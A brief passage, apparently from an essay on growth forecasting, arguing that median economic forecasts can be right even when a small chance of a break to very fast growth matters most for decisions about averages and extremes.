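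The median forecasts of economists and statisticians could therefore be right even if there is a meaningful chance of a break. For decisions that depend on the average or the extremes, such as how to prepare for very fast growth, the probability of a break matters far more than whether ordinary growth will be 2% or 2.5%.
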